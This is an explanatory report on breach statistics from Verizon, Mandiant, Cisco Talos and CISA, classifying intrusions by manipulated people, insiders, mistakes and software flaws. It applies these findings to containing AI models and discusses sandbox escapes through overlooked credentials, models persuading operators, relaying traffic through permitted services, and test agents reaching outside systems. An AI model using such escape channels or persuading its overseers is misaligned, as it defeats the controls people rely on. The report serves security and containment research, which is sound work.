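# Compromise through people and through software in real breaches, and what it implies for containing AI

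## What counts as compromise through people, through software and through error

A data breach happens when someone obtains an organisation's information without permission. Intruders get in by deceiving or recruiting a person who already has access, by exploiting a flaw in software, or by finding an opening that somebody left by mistake, such as an exposed password. Investigators have sorted breaches by route for many years. The *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, from the US telecoms company Verizon, is the 19th edition of one such survey. AI developers now face a similar problem in keeping capable models inside restricted environments. In 2026, some AI agents under test reached real systems outside those environments. A developer who wants the restrictions to hold has to decide how much effort to put into securing software, checking settings, and protecting the few people who could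 be talked into loosening the restrictions.

### An ordinary intrusion

South Staffordshire Water supplies about 1.6 million people in parts of the English Midlands and Cambridge. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, reconstructed an attack on the company in its *Penalty Notice to South Staffordshire Plc & South Staffordshire Water Plc* (2026).

On 11 September 2020 somebody at the company opened the attachment to a phishing email, and it installed a program that let the intruder control the computer remotely. Phishing is social engineering by message, and social engineering means manipulating a person into giving access, information or approval. This was the initial access, the first step by which an intruder gets into a system. Nothing visible followed for 20 months. On 17 May 2022 the intruder began moving from machine to machine with a domain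 administrator account, which has the highest level of control over a company's network, and reached twenty machines over the next weeks. Two of the servers that govern logins still lacked a fix for a flaw that had been public since August 2020. The intruder used an exploit against it, a technique or piece of code that turns a flaw into access. Staff noticed only in July, when systems slowed down. By November about 4.1 terabytes of company data had appeared on the dark web, including personal details of 633,887 people.

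The ICO fined the company £963,900 for four failures. Accounts had more privileges than they needed, monitoring was limited, obsolete software was still running, and the company managed vulnerabilities badly. In December 2021 an outside security team was monitoring 5% of the IT environment, and the company could produce no vulnerability scan from the period between the email and the intruder's return. None of the four findings concerns the person who opened the attachment. The first step makes this a phishing case, but it is also a case of the excess privilege, missing monitoring and unpatched software that turned one infected computer into terabytes of stolen data.

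### Four classes of failure

A coding scheme with four classes can handle a case like this if it classifies each step of an attack rather than the attack as a whole.

- A person manipulated: someone induces an employee or contractor to do something that gives access. The South Staffordshire email belongs here. So does the 2025 breach at the airline Qantas, where, as the records-management association RIMPA recounts in *OAIC Concludes Preliminary Inquiries into Qantas Data Breach* (2026), a caller deceived a worker at an overseas contact centre into opening up customer information. It affected about 5.1 million Australians.
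- An insider acting deliberately: a person with legitimate access misuses it. The Australian privacy regulator, the OAIC, describes one in its *Notifiable data breaches report January to June 2024* (2024). Over two years an employee of a health service looked up more than 20,000 people and passed information to an outsider for money.
- A mistake nobody induced: an error in set-up or handling exposes something. When the error gives access to a system or a data store, it is a misconfiguration.
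- A software flaw: the intruder exploits a defect in software or hardware and deceives no one. The term for this is technical compromise.

A bribed employee belongs in the insider class because they know what is happening. Bribery and recruitment still count as human-targeted compromise, as deception and pressure do, because the attacker gets in by influencing a person. The insider class is narrower than in official US usage. In its glossary entry for *insider threat*, the US standards agency NIST includes harm that a person does "wittingly or unwittingly", which would cover any employee who clicked on a malicious link.

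Verizon codes its cases using VERIS, a shared vocabulary with seven categories of action: malware, hacking, social, misuse, physical, error and environmental. Social, misuse and error correspond roughly to the manipulated person, the insider and the mistake. Hacking does not correspond to the software flaw. The Queensland Government's *Vocabulary for event recording and incident sharing framework overview* defines hacking as any intentional attempt to get at information by circumventing logical security mechanisms, so a guessed password counts even when the software works perfectly. The malware category records what ran on a machine but not how it got there.

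Some steps are hard to classify. An unpatched server is both a software flaw and the result of someone's neglect. This report classifies such steps by what the intruder used, so the South Staffordshire servers count as software. The breach at Capita, a British outsourcing company, is harder to classify. According to the ICO's *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025), an employee's device "unintentionally downloaded" a malicious file in March 2023, and the company took 58 hours to isolate the device despite receiving an alert within ten minutes. The law firm Alston & Bird reports that investigators found no evidence of phishing and believed, without confirming it, that a web page had installed the file without the user's knowledge. The first step was manipulation if the page fooled the employee, or a software flaw if it attacked the browser. Nobody has settled which,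 so that step should remain unclassified.

### Why stolen credentials are hard to place

Credential abuse means logging in with a password, key or token that the intruder stole, bought or found exposed. The login itself looks normal. The credential was stolen or exposed earlier, often on another system and sometimes at another company.

The 2024 attack on Change Healthcare, an American processor of medical claims, shows how little a login with stolen credentials reveals about how they were stolen. Andrew Witty, then chief executive of its parent company, told the US Senate Finance Committee that on 12 February criminals used compromised credentials to enter a remote-access portal that lacked multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. They then moved through the network, copied data and released ransomware nine days later. The trade publication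 Cybersecurity Dive reported that the company was fairly confident the credentials had been stolen earlier and sold on the dark web. The original theft may have begun with a phishing message, malware on a home computer or a leak from an unrelated website. The missing second factor was also a set-up mistake, so the same login could fall into three of the four classes.

The OAIC keeps a separate category for credentials compromised by an unknown method. In the first half of 2024 that category held 49 notifications, against 63 for credentials lost to phishing and 16 for passwords that attackers guessed by brute force. So in 38% of these credential incidents, the reporting organisation could not tell how the credential had been compromised. Verizon's figure for credential abuse is 13% of breaches if only the first known step counts, and 39% if any step counts. The sensible rule is to code a login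 by how its credential was compromised when investigators know, and otherwise to leave credential abuse as a class of its own. Assigning the unknowns to "people" would inflate the human share by an amount nobody can check.

### Two problems under the word "human"

Breach surveys often count manipulation and mistakes together. Verizon's "human element" category covers breaches in which someone was deceived, someone made a mistake or credentials were misused. Verizon has excluded malicious insiders from it since the 2024 edition of its report, as the training organisation SANS notes in *Tackling Modern Human Risks in Cybersecurity* (2024). In the 2025 edition, credential abuse was the largest component, ahead of social engineering, according to a chart reproduced by the security company DomainTools. The total is therefore much higher than the share of breaches in which someone was deceived.

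The distinction matters in practice because a manipulator adapts. If a filter catches one message, the sender writes another. A mistake stays in place until someone finds it, so the remedy is to make mistakes hard to commit and quick to discover. The OAIC advises organisations to assume that human error will occur and to design for it, and two of its cases show why. One organisation switched a cloud storage area from private to public while developers built an application, then forgot to switch it back before customers began uploading identity documents. At a health provider, an employee made a folder of referrals public while adding a file to it. Teaching these people to distrust strangers would not have helped, but a default that blocks public access, or a weekly automatic check, probably would have. The reverse is true of the Qantas case, where an attacker manipulated a contact-centre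 worker and checking storage settings would not have helped.

Pretexting and phishing are forms of manipulation that need separate treatment. In pretexting, the attacker invents a situation and a role, such as a locked-out colleague, and wins the victim's trust in a live exchange, often by telephone. Verizon's analysts stress that the exchange is live. Staff can read a phishing message at their own pace, so they can learn to inspect the sender and the link. A caller answers objections as they come up, so the defence has to be a rule about what a help desk may never grant on a caller's word. Such a rule is harder to teach to people whose job is to be helpful.

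Most errors in the breach statistics don't give anyone access to a system. Of the 156 human-error breaches notified to the OAIC in the half-year, 60 were emails sent to the wrong recipient, and the median error affected two people. Only the minority that leave storage public, expose keys or leave open a network route that should have been closed matter for how an intruder or an AI model gains access.

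### From breaking in to getting out

Containment is the set of technical and organisational limits on what an AI system can reach and affect. Older writing also calls it "boxing" or "confinement". In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) gave two purposes for containing artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level ability: to stop the system from tampering with its environment without authorisation, and to keep testers' observations of it trustworthy. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment in which a model runs, though *AI Sandboxes* (2026) reserves the word for environments that also include monitoring, ways to intervene and ways to capture evidence. An escape channel is a route by which a contained model could gain access that nobody gave it. An operator is a person who runs or reviews a contained model or can change its access.

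The same classes of failure apply to containing AI, with little change. Sandboxes are made of software, which has flaws, and people also set them up wrongly. Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, built an escape test with an outer layer of isolation. During development, they found that models sometimes got out through default login credentials that the testers had overlooked in that layer. Babcock and colleagues warned that even an air gap, the physical separation of a computer from all networks, can fail because developers connect things to get around a technical problem. They also considered operators a weak point, since a clever enough system might persuade or trick one of them into releasing it.

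The largest difference between an outside attacker and a model is where they start. An outside attacker has to get in, and much of the breach literature is about that step. A model that runs code in a sandbox is already executing commands on the developer's hardware, by design, so Marchand and colleagues treat initial access as given. The South Staffordshire breach starts to resemble a model's position in May 2022, when an intruder was on one machine in a network full of excess privileges, unpatched servers and unmonitored traffic. NIST defines an insider as an authorised "entity" inside the security perimeter that uses its access in unapproved ways, which would fit a misbehaving model as written. However, a model in a sandbox with a sound boundary is an outsider to everything beyond it, and a model that did reach the internet would be an outsider to other organisations, much like any remote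 attacker.

A model in a sandbox may also have less time than a human intruder. The South Staffordshire intruder was able to wait 20 months, but developers commonly discard a test sandbox after use, and Babcock and colleagues say a container needs a secure reset that restores the hardware to a pristine state. However, a model can run in many copies, and a weakness that one copy finds may work for all the others in identical sandboxes. Each attempt in the experiments by Marchand and colleagues often cost about a dollar, so a failed attempt matters little unless somebody is watching for it.

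A contained AI system meets fewer people than a phishing campaign does, but it may talk to them more often. A phishing campaign can reach a whole workforce and needs only one success. Suppose, for illustration, that each approach works one time in a hundred, independently of the rest. The chance of at least one success in *n* approaches is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 99% for 500 employees and about 5% for five operators. But a model may talk to the same five people every day, which adds up to 500 approaches in 100 days and raises the chance to about 99% again.

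In the second case, where a model tries to persuade its operators, the attempts are probably not independent. Someone who has refused once is likely to refuse again, and a single reported attempt can lead the developer to shut the model down, whereas an outside attacker whose email fails can try the next address. Operators also know they are talking to a model and can keep the transcript. But the model may have a working relationship with them in which its advice has usually been good, while a pretexting caller has to fake that kind of relationship within minutes. Babcock and colleagues concluded that beyond some level of intelligence an untrusted system should not hold two-way conversations at all. They also acknowledged that restricting output to a few multiple-choice answers would severely reduce the system's usefulness. Marchand and colleagues did not test persuasion of operators, so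 their results cover only software and configuration.

### Why breach shares do not measure difficulty

The shares in a breach survey show which routes attackers used, not how hard each route is. Attackers tend to choose the easiest route that defenders have left open. On the web page presenting its 2026 report, Verizon interprets the rise of software exploits as hackers turning from tricking people to exploiting systems. Yet phishing kept the same share as the year before, and defenders had fallen behind on repairs. The median time to fix a flaw already known to be under attack rose from 32 days to 43, while the typical organisation had about 50% more of these flaws to fix. Exploits may have gained share because more flaws stayed open for longer, while people were as easy to fool as before. A route can also be rare but easy if attackers have not needed it. An AI developer who patches promptly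 and cuts off the network, but lets ten people approve exceptions over chat, has changed how hard each route is, so the shares from ordinary companies give little guide to which is now easiest.

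## What breach datasets count, and why their shares differ

Attackers got in by exploiting software flaws in 31% of the breaches in Verizon's 2026 report and 32% of the cases in *M-Trends 2026*, the annual review from Mandiant, an incident-response company that Google owns. Talos, the security arm of the network-equipment maker Cisco, put the share at 18% for the first quarter of 2026, down from a high of 62% in the second half of 2025. The three organisations deal with different victims, define their categories differently and calculate shares from different totals, which explains most of the disagreement between their figures and some of the agreement.

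### How one survey arrives at 31%, 39% and 62%

Verizon's main charts cover 22,624 breaches between 1 November 2024 and 31 October 2025. Nearly a hundred contributors, including police forces, forensic firms, law firms and insurers, supply the cases. Verizon counts an event as a breach only when it is confirmed that data reached an unauthorised person, so it excludes attacks that only knock a website offline.

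To determine how intruders got in, the analysts first exclude 1,750 breaches caused by employees' errors and 766 in which insiders misused their access, because nobody broke in. That leaves about 20,100 breaches, and the entry-point figures are based on 19,905. For each of these, they record the first step of the attack that they can determine. That step was exploiting a flaw in 31% of breaches, phishing in 16%, credential abuse in 13% and pretexting in 6%.

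Those four shares add up to 66%. Almost no breaches dropped out of the sample, so the remaining third (some 6,800 breaches) probably consists of rarer routes and attacks whose first step nobody could describe precisely. Verizon mentions a large "Other" group of hacking and malware actions that certainly happened but that contributors saw too little of to classify.

The best-known figures from the report answer different questions:

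| Figure | What it counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| 31% | An exploited flaw was the first known step | 19,905 breaches, without errors and insider misuse |
| 16% | Phishing was the first known step | The same 19,905 |
| 13% | Credential abuse was the first known step | The same 19,905 |
| 39% | Credential abuse occurred at any step | The same 19,905 |
| 21% | Someone manipulated a person at any step | All 22,624 breaches |
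| 16% or 17% | The breach fits the "Social Engineering" pattern | All 22,624 breaches |
| 62% | A human element was present | All breaches |

One breach can count toward several rows. Suppose an intruder exploits a flaw in a company's remote-access device, copies passwords from a machine behind it, and uses one to log in to a file server. The breach counts toward the 31% because the exploit came first, and toward the 39% because the intruder later used a stolen password. It also counts toward the 62%, even though the intruder deceived nobody, because the human element includes misused credentials. Someone was manipulated in 21% of all breaches, about a third of the 62%.

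In Verizon's report, 16% is the figure for three different shares. It is phishing's share of first steps, the share that credential abuse would have had under the previous year's method, and the share of breaches in the Social Engineering pattern, a family of similar incidents that Verizon sorts partly by machine learning. The cover prints 17% for the pattern, and 3,814 of 22,624 breaches is 16.9%. The 21% in the table is broader because it counts breaches in which someone manipulated a person, whatever their pattern. By these percentages, roughly 900 of those breaches ended up in other patterns, presumably because what followed looked more like a ransomware attack.

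Comparing first steps with all steps shows where in an attack each route tends to occur. Exploited flaws are the first step in 31% of breaches and appear at any step in 32%. Manipulation also changes little, from about 4,400 breaches that begin with phishing or pretexting to about 4,750 that involve manipulation at any step. Credential abuse triples, from 13% to 39%. Some of this may reflect thin records, since a contributor who knows only one thing about a breach will record it as the start, but the gap for credentials is too large for that to explain all of it. Intruders mostly use stolen passwords and keys to get further in, so the 39% is more informative than the 13% for anyone containing a model that already runs code inside a developer's network.

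### What the incident responders found

Mandiant's figures come from more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025, and its percentages are shares of only those cases in which it could identify an entry point. Exploits were the most common entry point for the sixth year in a row, at 32%. Voice phishing was second at 11%, followed by "prior compromise" at 10%, in which one group uses access that another had already gained. Stolen credentials fell to 9% from 16% a year earlier. Web compromise, which covers malicious advertisements, manipulated search results and infected sites, accounted for 8%. Email phishing and insiders accounted for 6% each, compromised third parties for 5%, and other entry points for the remaining 13%.

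In these figures, email phishing's share fell from 22% in 2022 to 17% in 2023, 14% in 2024 and 6% in 2025. Mandiant now separates attacks in which a live person steers the conversation from attacks that rely on a message alone, because automated filters stop message-only attacks far more readily.

The most common route also depends on what the attacker wants and what kind of system holds it. In ransomware cases, prior compromise was the most common, at 30%, twice its share in 2024. For attacks on online business software, Mandiant's main examples are telephone campaigns. Through the first half of 2025, one group persuaded employees to hand over credentials and to authorise an application that the attackers controlled, which gave access to company data. Another posed as staff who needed a help desk to reset a password or a second login factor. This makes sense because the provider of a cloud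 service usually maintains the software, while the customer decides who may log in and what they may do. An attacker who wants one customer's data can therefore target that customer's accounts without attacking the provider's code. Verizon found that many of the widely reported cloud incidents of 2025 resulted from missing multi-factor authentication, credentials that nobody had replaced, or accounts with excessive privileges.

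In Cisco Talos's data, the leading entry route changed twice within a year. Phishing led in the first half of 2025. Attackers then began exploiting flaws in self-hosted servers running Microsoft SharePoint, a document-sharing product, and the share for exploitation of internet-facing applications rose to as much as 62%. As emergency patches and better detection spread, that share fell to 18% in the first quarter of 2026. By then phishing led again, with over a third of the cases whose entry point was known, followed by logins with valid accounts at 24%.

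Cisco Talos's shares rest on very few cases. Its list of techniques includes valid accounts as a way in about four times and exploitation about three times. Together with the percentages, these counts suggest a total of about 17 cases, so one case moves a share by about six points. If two phishing victims had called another company instead of Talos, phishing and valid accounts would have tied.

### Why the figures disagree

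Much of the difference depends on who the victims are. In Verizon's data, exploited flaws account for 20% of entry points in healthcare, 22% in finance, 40% in public administration and 42% in retail. Across its four world regions, the share ranges from 30% to 47%. A dataset made up entirely of healthcare victims would give 20%, and one split evenly between healthcare and retail would give 31%, which are the same as Verizon's overall figures for the two most recent years. Nothing suggests that Verizon's mix of victims changed that much, but such a change could produce the same swing by itself. The mix also differs between datasets. Mandiant's largest group of clients is in high technology, at 17% of investigations, while public bodies and healthcare providers each made up 24% of the Cisco Talos caseload.

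Verizon's mix of sources changed somewhat for the 2026 edition, as it added contributors and collected more bulk data on public extortion and espionage campaigns and on the activity of ransomware groups. Such campaigns often rely on a single flaw in one product. Data from criminals can also be unreliable, because ransomware groups publish lists of victims to frighten others into paying. When Verizon compared these lists with payments it could trace, the median group had received money from only about 9% of its named victims. Verizon suspects that a significant share of the names are invented or recycled.

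Small and medium-sized businesses show how much the source of the data matters. They account for 7,152 breaches, close to a third of the dataset, and Verizon attributes 100% of these to outsiders with financial motives. Some small companies very likely also had breaches caused by misdirected emails or thieving employees, but these probably went unreported because the contributors learn about small companies through ransomware and similar attacks. The missing errors probably explain part of why the human-element share for these businesses is 45%, lower than for the dataset as a whole.

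The datasets also define third-party breaches differently. Verizon finds third-party involvement in 48% of breaches, while Mandiant gives third-party compromise as the entry point in 5%. The figures are compatible because Verizon includes cases in which an intruder exploited a flaw in a vendor's product on the victim's own machines, so most of its exploit cases count as third-party cases. Mandiant counts only cases in which the intruder broke into one organisation and used that access to reach another.

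The definition of "exploits" matters just as much. Mandiant counts a flaw in that category only if it has a CVE identifier, a number in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. SQL injection, in which an intruder slips database commands into a web form, is classed as "other" when the flaw is in a company's own website and has no CVE identifier. Mandiant also puts ClickFix, a trick in which a web page persuades visitors to paste a malicious command into their own computer, under "other". That category therefore includes both attacks on software flaws and manipulation of people.

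All three organisations count victims, so one exploit that works against hundreds of companies adds hundreds of breaches, while a bribed employee usually adds one. The flaws Mandiant saw most often in 2025 were in three business products, including SharePoint, and attackers had exploited them before the makers issued a fix. According to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026), the malware family its investigators saw most often was one that intruders installed after breaking into another of the three, Oracle's E-Business Suite. If nobody finds a comparable flaw in a widely used product in a given year, exploits will account for a lower share of that year's breaches, even if software in general is no safer.

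#### Entry points that nobody could identify

Shares of known entry points are reliable only if the unknown ones resemble them, and there is good reason to think they don't. Many companies delete their logs after 90 days. Mandiant reports that intruders who used the particularly stealthy BRICKSTORM backdoor stayed for 393 days on average, by which time the evidence of how they got in was usually gone. Such intruders favour network devices such as routers and remote-access gateways, which often cannot run security software. Exploits probably opened many of these devices, so leaving out the unknown cases probably understates their share. Poor records affect ordinary cases too, and in 18% of the Cisco Talos engagements the logs were too thin for a proper investigation.

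The bias probably runs the other way for stolen credentials. The SANS Institute reports that Verizon's analysts attributed a huge proportion of credential theft to phishing but often could not prove it in a given case. The 2026 edition of Verizon's report compared ransomware victims with records of leaked passwords. About 73% of the victims had suffered a credential leak within the year, and half of those had one in the 95 days before the attack became public. Many victims would have had a recent leak by coincidence, however, because Verizon also found that small organisations had a median of seven such leaks a year and larger ones about 20.

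The "prior compromise" category also hides how attackers got in. The group that breaks in first often uses malicious advertisements or ClickFix, which both rely on deceiving someone, and then hands access to a second group that steals data or deploys ransomware. Mandiant found that the median time between the break-in and the hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, which suggests that the groups now arrange the transfer in advance. Investigators who start with the second group may record "prior compromise" and leave the deceived employee out of the statistics.

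#### Insiders and errors

Companies don't hire a forensic firm like Mandiant when a clerk emails a spreadsheet to the wrong address, so errors are absent from Mandiant's list of entry points. The Australian privacy regulator's register includes even very small errors. Verizon's dataset is in between, and its error share has fallen from 25% of breaches in the 2024 edition to 12% and then 8%. But Verizon also writes that errors caused breaches slightly more often than the year before. Both can be true only if the number of errors rose while the number of recorded attacks rose faster, so the falling share is not evidence that employees became more careful.

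Deliberate misuse by insiders shows the same pattern, falling from 8% to 7% to 3% over those editions. Verizon attributes part of the decline to changes in who contributes data and how well those contributors can detect insiders. Insiders are hard to detect because they use access their employer granted, and some cases are found only when someone reviews the recent activity of an employee who has resigned. Misuse is also often milder than it sounds. Convenience was the motive in 60% of the misuse breaches, as when someone sends files to a private account to work at home, and money was the motive in 33%.

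Mandiant's insiders are a different group. Most were North Korean IT workers, who get remote jobs under false identities, and some were employees or contractors whom criminals had bribed for their credentials. Their share rose from 5% to 6%. Both datasets probably miss many insiders, but neither shows how many.

### The figures recoded

The table below sorts these entry points into the four classes of failure, with separate rows for credentials of unknown origin and for categories that mix classes. Verizon's shares are converted to percentages of all breaches to put errors and insiders on the same scale as attacks, so exploited flaws show 27% instead of 31%. Columns may not add up to 100 because of rounding.

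| Class | Verizon, Nov 2024 to Oct 2025 | Mandiant, 2025 | Cisco Talos, Jan to Mar 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person manipulated | 19% (phishing, pretexting) | 17% (voice 11%, email 6%) | Over a third |
| An insider acting deliberately | 3% (mostly for convenience) | 6% (mostly North Korean IT workers) | No figure |
| A mistake nobody induced | 8% (includes lost and misdirected data) | No category | No category |
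| A software flaw | 27% | 32% | 18% |
| Credential abuse, origin unknown | 11% | 9% | 24% |
| Cannot be recoded | 31% (rarer or unclear routes) | 36% (prior compromise 10%, web 8%, third parties 5%, other 13%) | Under a quarter |

Several entries are uncertain. The North Korean workers deceive a recruiter before they become insiders, so most of that 6% could move up a row. The mistakes row includes misdirected mail, so it overstates the mistakes that matter for access. Other rows also contain mistakes. One of Cisco Talos's valid-account cases began when an access token accidentally appeared on a public website, which is a misconfiguration by the definition used here.

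With the categories aligned, Verizon and Mandiant look fairly similar. Software flaws lead manipulated people by eight points in Verizon's data and by 15 in Mandiant's. Either lead could disappear, because 42% of Verizon's breaches and 45% of Mandiant's cases sit in the bottom two rows, which place them in neither class. The two classes would tie if manipulation began about 60% of Verizon's unplaced breaches, or two thirds of Mandiant's, and software flaws began the rest. Those proportions are high but possible, since many stolen passwords may come from phishing and many hand-offs begin with a deceptive web page. The lead for software flaws could also be larger than the table shows, because some third-party cases began with a flaw and the table leaves out long espionage intrusions.

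Software flaws appear to be the most common *identified* way in, and deceiving people appears to be comparably common. The figures don't support a more precise conclusion, and they give no basis for dividing a security budget in proportion to the rows.

### Whether attackers switch channel when defences change

Strengthening one defence helps less than it appears to if attackers move to another route whenever one is closed. Kutscher (2026), a vice president at Mandiant, makes this argument about phishing in *M-Trends 2026*, writing that attackers turned to the telephone as automated controls against email improved. Mandiant's figures are consistent with this. Email and voice phishing together made up 17% of its cases in 2025, the same share as email phishing alone in 2023. Mandiant describes voice phishing as noticeably more common than in previous years, so the combined share has fallen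 much less than the email figure suggests.

Better email filters explain Verizon's data less well. Phishing held steady at 16% of first steps there while its share collapsed in Mandiant's data, and email remained the main vehicle for social engineering. Better filters should have affected both sets of victims, but perhaps Mandiant's clients have better filters because they can afford to spend more on security. Whatever the reason, it is too early to dismiss email as a threat.

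The evidence for a shift from people to software is weaker. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) presents 2026 as the first time that exploits overtook stolen credentials, but in Mandiant's cases exploits had already led for five years. Part of the fall in Verizon's figure for credential abuse, from 22% to 13%, comes from a change in method. The 2026 edition was the first to track pretexting as an entry point, so some breaches that would once have counted as credential abuse now count as pretexting. Under the old method, the figure would have been 16%. The remaining six-point drop may be real, since Mandiant recorded a seven-point drop over roughly the same period.

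The reversals at Cisco Talos could occur even if no attackers switched methods. Suppose an investigator handles ten phishing cases, ten credential cases and five exploits in one quarter, and a newly discovered flaw adds 30 more exploits in the next. The share of exploits rises from 20% to 64%, and phishing falls from 40% to 18%, although the number of phishing cases is the same. Once the flaw is patched and the extra exploits stop, phishing's share rises again. To show that attackers moved to the flaw and then went back to phishing, one would need to follow the same groups over time, or at least compare the number of cases rather than their shares.

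Evidence about particular groups is more persuasive. Callers who ask help desks to change a target's multi-factor settings are trying to get around a specific defence, and they would have no reason to do so if passwords were enough. In its first-quarter cases, Cisco Talos found intruders registering their own devices as the second factor on accounts they had already compromised. These attackers still used credentials to target the same accounts, but they changed the step at which they dealt with the defence.

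The best-documented substitution is in the tools intruders use once they are inside. Security software has become better at recognising attackers' remote-control tools, and within Verizon's largest pattern of intrusions the use of such backdoors fell by 27%. The use of legitimate remote-administration software, which many companies already permit, rose by 240%. In Mandiant's investigations, Cobalt Strike's BEACON, a well-known remote-control program, similarly fell to fourth place after five years as the most frequently seen malware. The case for substitution rests on the agreement between the two datasets, a specific defence, and a replacement that does the same job as the tool that stopped working.

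The trends suggest that attackers make the smallest change that gets them past an obstacle, such as switching from email to telephone or from a custom backdoor to an approved tool. That is a reason to check which similar routes remain open after adding a defence. A company that filters email should expect phone calls, for example, and a developer who blocks a model's direct network access should check which permitted services could relay its traffic.

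### Figures from before the strongest AI models

Verizon's last incidents date from October 2025 and Mandiant's from December. According to Computer Weekly's *Vulnerability exploitation now primary origin of data breaches*, Verizon gathered its data and largely compiled its report before Anthropic released Claude Mythos, a model that unsettled the security industry. Verizon wrote its section on AI and software flaws in February 2026 and had to update it before publication in May. It now advises companies to expect many patches as AI finds more flaws.

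Attackers used AI in 2025 mostly for familiar work. Anthropic gave Verizon data on 793 malicious users of its models it had acted against between March 2025 and February 2026. Of the initial-access techniques these users sought help with, 44% involved phishing and 32% involved exploiting flaws. Less than 2.5% of all the techniques observed were rare, meaning that at most one known malicious program used them. Because phishing's share of breaches had barely changed in several years, Verizon concluded that better-written messages might not be fooling more employees, though they could be helping criminals defraud individuals, who are not covered by its data. Kutscher also did not regard 2025 as a year in which breaches resulted directly from AI. Cisco Talos was first able to identify the AI tool behind a phishing campaign in early 2026, when attackers used an AI website builder to make a fake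 login page.

These datasets are thus a baseline, and one pattern in them may already be weakening. Verizon examined about 1,000 vulnerabilities over six years and found that attackers tend to abandon old flaws. Once a flaw has gone unexploited for a month, the chance that someone exploits it within the next 30 days falls by about half. It falls by half again at three months, and once more at around nine months. Verizon's explanation is that attackers can manage only so many exploits at once, because they have to write them and maintain the systems that scan for targets. It warns that AI could overturn this assumption. If exploits become much easier to write and run, attackers will have less reason to give up on old flaws, and the share of breaches that begin with software could rise even if people remain just as easy to fool.

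## What authorised attacks on organisations show

Breach surveys record only attacks that succeeded, so they can't show how often a route fails. Organisations can learn some of this by inviting specialists to attack them. The testers know whom they emailed, which servers they probed and how each attempt turned out, and afterwards they can compare their log with what the defenders noticed.

### Penetration tests, red teams and assumed breaches

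A penetration test aims to find as many vulnerabilities as possible, so testers announce it beforehand, keep to a limited scope and cooperate with the defenders (FedTech, 2025). A red team needs only one way in, and its members attack as a real adversary would. Most of the defenders don't know about the exercise, because it also tests whether they notice the attack. A few employees, called trusted agents, do know. They supply targets and can tell colleagues when an alarm comes from the exercise.

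In an assumed-breach exercise, somebody at the organisation deliberately runs the testers' program on a chosen computer, and the testers see how far they can get from there. This doesn't measure how hard it is to break in, but of the authorised attacks, it gives testers the starting position closest to that of a model in a sandbox.

### What CISA's yearly figures count

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) tests the security of federal agencies, state and local bodies and operators of critical infrastructure, and publishes analyses of what worked. An assessment can combine penetration testing, social engineering, a review of settings and a test of how defenders respond. The analysis for fiscal year 2023, CISA (2024), covers 143 assessments by the agency and the US Coast Guard. Axios' *How Trump 2.0 has shaped and shrunk the top U.S. cyber agency* (2026) reports that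 CISA lost more than a third of its workforce in 2025, so later analyses may be delayed.

Testers succeeded most often with valid accounts, logging in to a real account with, for example, a default, stolen or guessed password in 41% of successful entries. The accompanying chart, CISA's *FY23 Risk and Vulnerability Assessments (RVA) Results* (2024), shows phishing in its various forms at close to 40% and exploits against internet-facing applications at only 5% or 6%.

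CISA calls these percentages success rates, but they add up to 100% across all techniques, so they must be shares of the successes. If testers sent a thousand phishing emails and one worked, then tried one default password and it worked too, each technique would get 50%. CISA does not give the number of failures. The smallest share, 0.31%, looks like a single success, and all the shares then match whole numbers out of 327, from 135 for valid accounts to one for planted hardware.

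"Valid accounts" also covers more than initial access, because CISA includes accounts that testers used from inside the network. Its main example is cracking password hashes, the scrambled copies of passwords that computers store. A tester usually has to take those from a system they already control. A rate per organisation is available for cracking hashes, which gave testers a domain administrator account in 89% of the Coast Guard's assessments.

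These figures are weak evidence of a trend. In fiscal year 2021, CISA (2022) attributed 51% of successful entries to valid accounts, across 112 assessments. Nearly 40% of those assessments were at water and wastewater utilities, according to WaterISAC's *CISA's FY21 Risk and Vulnerability Assessments* (2022), so a change in the mix of clients could explain the fall to 41%. CISA also warns on its *Risk and Vulnerability Assessments* page that the sample is too small for rigorous statistics.

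CISA has published results that include failed attempts only for phishing. Its *Phishing Infographic*, from December 2022, draws on the agency's own test campaigns. About one email in ten led someone to open a malicious attachment or link, and eight organisations in ten had at least one victim. Protections at the edge of the network let through 70% of the malicious files and links, while protections on employees' computers let through 15%. Only 13% of the targeted employees reported the attempt.

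If each email had an independent one-in-ten chance of fooling its recipient, 15 emails would fool at least one person in eight organisations out of ten. Testers presumably sent most organisations more than that, so those without a victim were probably not just lucky. A filter may have stopped the whole campaign. A click also doesn't always lead to a compromise, because software on the computer may still block what the employee opened. No comparable figure exists for exploits, because CISA doesn't publish how many servers its testers probed without success.

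### A red-team exercise followed through

CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, from November 2024, recounts about three months of attacks on an American critical-infrastructure organisation that had asked for the test.

The team first targeted people, sending tailored emails to 13 employees chosen because they were likely to deal with outsiders. One replied and ran two malicious files, but a technical control that the team hadn't known about blocked both. A breach survey would not include this attempt because it didn't lead to a breach.

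The team then searched the organisation's internet-facing systems and found an old, unpatched service with a publicly known flaw. On the same server it found a web shell, a small program that lets anyone who can reach it run commands. An earlier security tester had probably left it there. The organisation's security staff had already reported the flaw, but its leaders had given the repair low priority. The defenders did not know about the web shell.

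After that the team relied mostly on insecure settings and unprotected credentials. The account behind the web shell had more rights than it needed. Administrators had loosened the protection on a shared file store to suit some older systems, and the team found 61 private login keys and a plaintext password there. Within a week the team had access to several servers, and after about two weeks it controlled a server that manages logins across the Windows network.

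The defenders began hunting only because CISA told them where to look, as the team thought the entry point so dangerous that it reported it straight away. Staff took the website off the public internet but left the server running, and declared an incident a week later. The defenders then did rather well, cutting the team back to four machines over several weeks and catching one intrusion by noticing that somebody was using an administrator's key at unusual times. Most of what they missed was on the network. They depended on security software on individual machines, and had nothing to alert them when an ordinary account on a Linux server queried the directory of the organisation's users and computers. Eventually the trusted agents and the team agreed that the defenders should stop blocking and only watch, so that the exercise could continue.

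The team never reached the network that runs physical equipment. It compromised workstations that administrators use on several sensitive networks, then waited for weeks, hoping someone would move one onto the equipment network. As far as the team could tell, none ever connected back from there. That is encouraging for anyone who relies on a separated network, although the intruder at South Staffordshire Water was able to wait 20 months.

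### The same emails, two different responses

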